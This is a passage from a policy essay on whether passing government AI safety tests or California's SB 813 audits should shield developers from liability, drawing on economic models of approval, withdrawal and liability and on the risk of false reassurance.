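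A developer that can't be held liable once its model passes the government's test has less reason to look for dangers the test missed. Suppose a model that has passed still has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and a further search costing $5 million would halve that chance. The search would save the developer $25 million on average if it is liable for the damage, but nothing if the pass fully protects it.

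Even without that protection, liability may be too weak. If the developer could pay no more than $100 million before going bankrupt, the search would save it only $2.5 million, so it wouldn't do the search. The largest AI companies could pay far more than $100 million, but a catastrophe could also cost far more than $1 billion.

Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study which liability rules work when learning about a danger is costly, a cap limits what the company can pay, and the regulator can impose a penalty only after damage occurs. They begin with the paint maker Sherwin-Williams, which a California court ordered in 2019 to pay hundreds of millions of dollars over lead paint from before the 1978 ban. The court essentially reasoned that paint makers knew, or should have known, about the danger. The "should have known" standard is important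 for AI because if a court punished developers only for dangers they knew about, their safest legal strategy would be to stop looking once the government's test was over.

California's legislature considered several ways for certification to affect a developer's liability before it passed SB 813. The first version of the bill made certification by an approved private body an affirmative defence, so a developer could defeat a claim by proving that its model had been certified. By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification instead created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise.

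The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A judge or jury can consider the audit and still find against the developer. Failing to follow one of the standards doesn't by itself create liability. The audits are voluntary, and the state has until January 2028 to set criteria for the organisations it will recognise.

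SB 813's approach to private audits of a company's internal controls and processes would also suit government tests fairly well, although the bill doesn't settle how much weight a court should give a pass from CAISI or the NSA. A court could treat a pass as evidence only about the ability, version and conditions that the evaluators tested. For example, a pass on the NSA's cyber benchmark wouldn't support the defense of a developer whose model had helped someone make a poison. A pass also shouldn't help a developer that withheld information from the evaluators or ignored later warnings.

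### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

The case for a legal shield is stronger for some products than for others. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, use a mathematical model to work out which ones. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, but nobody knows which. Let q be the probability that it is good, given the evidence so far. Before release, the company pays for tests that raise or lower q. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, but a bad product harms society for as long as it is on the market.

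An ideal planner would choose three thresholds for q. It would abandon the product before release if q fell to s, release it if q rose to S, and withdraw it later if q fell to z, which lies between s and S. If, for illustration, s were 30%, z 50% and S 80%, an unreleased product at 60% would need more testing. A product already on sale at 60% would stay on sale, because withdrawal is final in this model and a little more evidence might show that the product is good.

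The company's interests differ from the planner's because a bad product is as profitable to it as a good one until the product has to be withdrawn. Without regulation, it would release the product at once and never withdraw it. Liability and compulsory withdrawal can both get a bad product off the market at the same value of q, but they affect testing before release differently. Liability makes the whole venture less profitable, so the company gives up on testing sooner. If testing is cheap, the threat of compulsory withdrawal can lead the company to test for longer, because a product released on stronger evidence will probably stay on sale longer.

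The best combination of approval, withdrawal and liability rules depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. When these outside benefits are small, a company that needs approval keeps testing doubtful products for too long, because it would gain from an approval and wouldn't bear the harm. Henry and colleagues would then set approval and withdrawal at the planner's values and add liability to discourage the extra testing. When the outside benefits are large, as in their example of a vaccine in a pandemic, the company stops testing too early, and liability makes this worse. They would then drop liability and make approval and withdrawal more lenient.

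In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device protected its maker from certain lawsuits. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that approval of a drug and its label did not protect the manufacturer. Henry and colleagues think their results justify such protection only when the outside benefits are large.

It isn't clear where advanced AI models belong. A model that finds flaws in widely used software helps millions of people who never pay for it, which favours leniency. But when several companies sell similar models, the public loses only the difference between a withheld model and its nearest rival. On that view, the outside benefits of any single release are often modest, and the case for a shield is weak.

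Some of the assumptions also fit AI badly. Everyone in their model sees the test results, but the NSA's results are classified and CAISI no longer publishes its own. The basic version assumes that withdrawal costs nothing and works completely, so it doesn't apply to AI models with open weights. Their model also assumes that evidence arrives in small steps, so a regulator can watch q fall and act in time. A regulator would get no such warning about an AI model that looks acceptable until it helps with one catastrophe. Their results are therefore more useful for common, moderate harms, such as fraud or faulty code, than for the disasters that government evaluators mostly test for.

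### False reassurance

A government pass might also make people less careful. Customers may let a tested model use their email, money or computer systems when they would have refused an untested one. Developers may cut back on monitoring because an official body found nothing wrong.

In the earlier example, a test stops 160 of 200 dangerous models and lets 40 through. If passing the test made people trust those 40 so much more that each did five times as much harm, the test would not reduce total harm. A fivefold increase seems unlikely for most uses, but a smaller one would still cancel part of the benefit. Such an increase is easiest to imagine with AI agents, because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on what its user lets it access.

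Medical devices offer limited evidence of what happens after official approval. According to figures that Williams and Scurrell cite, only 9% of the AI-based health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance once they are in use. Registration may have made companies complacent, or companies may not plan for surveillance because it is expensive and nobody insists on it. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare these tools with similar ones that never went through the FDA.

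California law requires the state agency that sets the criteria for auditors to state prominently on its website that publishing these criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), but few chatbot users will read that page.

Customers could do more with a specific warning than with a general disclaimer. For example, a company that knew GPT-6 Astra had often asked permission before carrying out simulated attacks could make sure a person was there to refuse. AISI published the finding on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.
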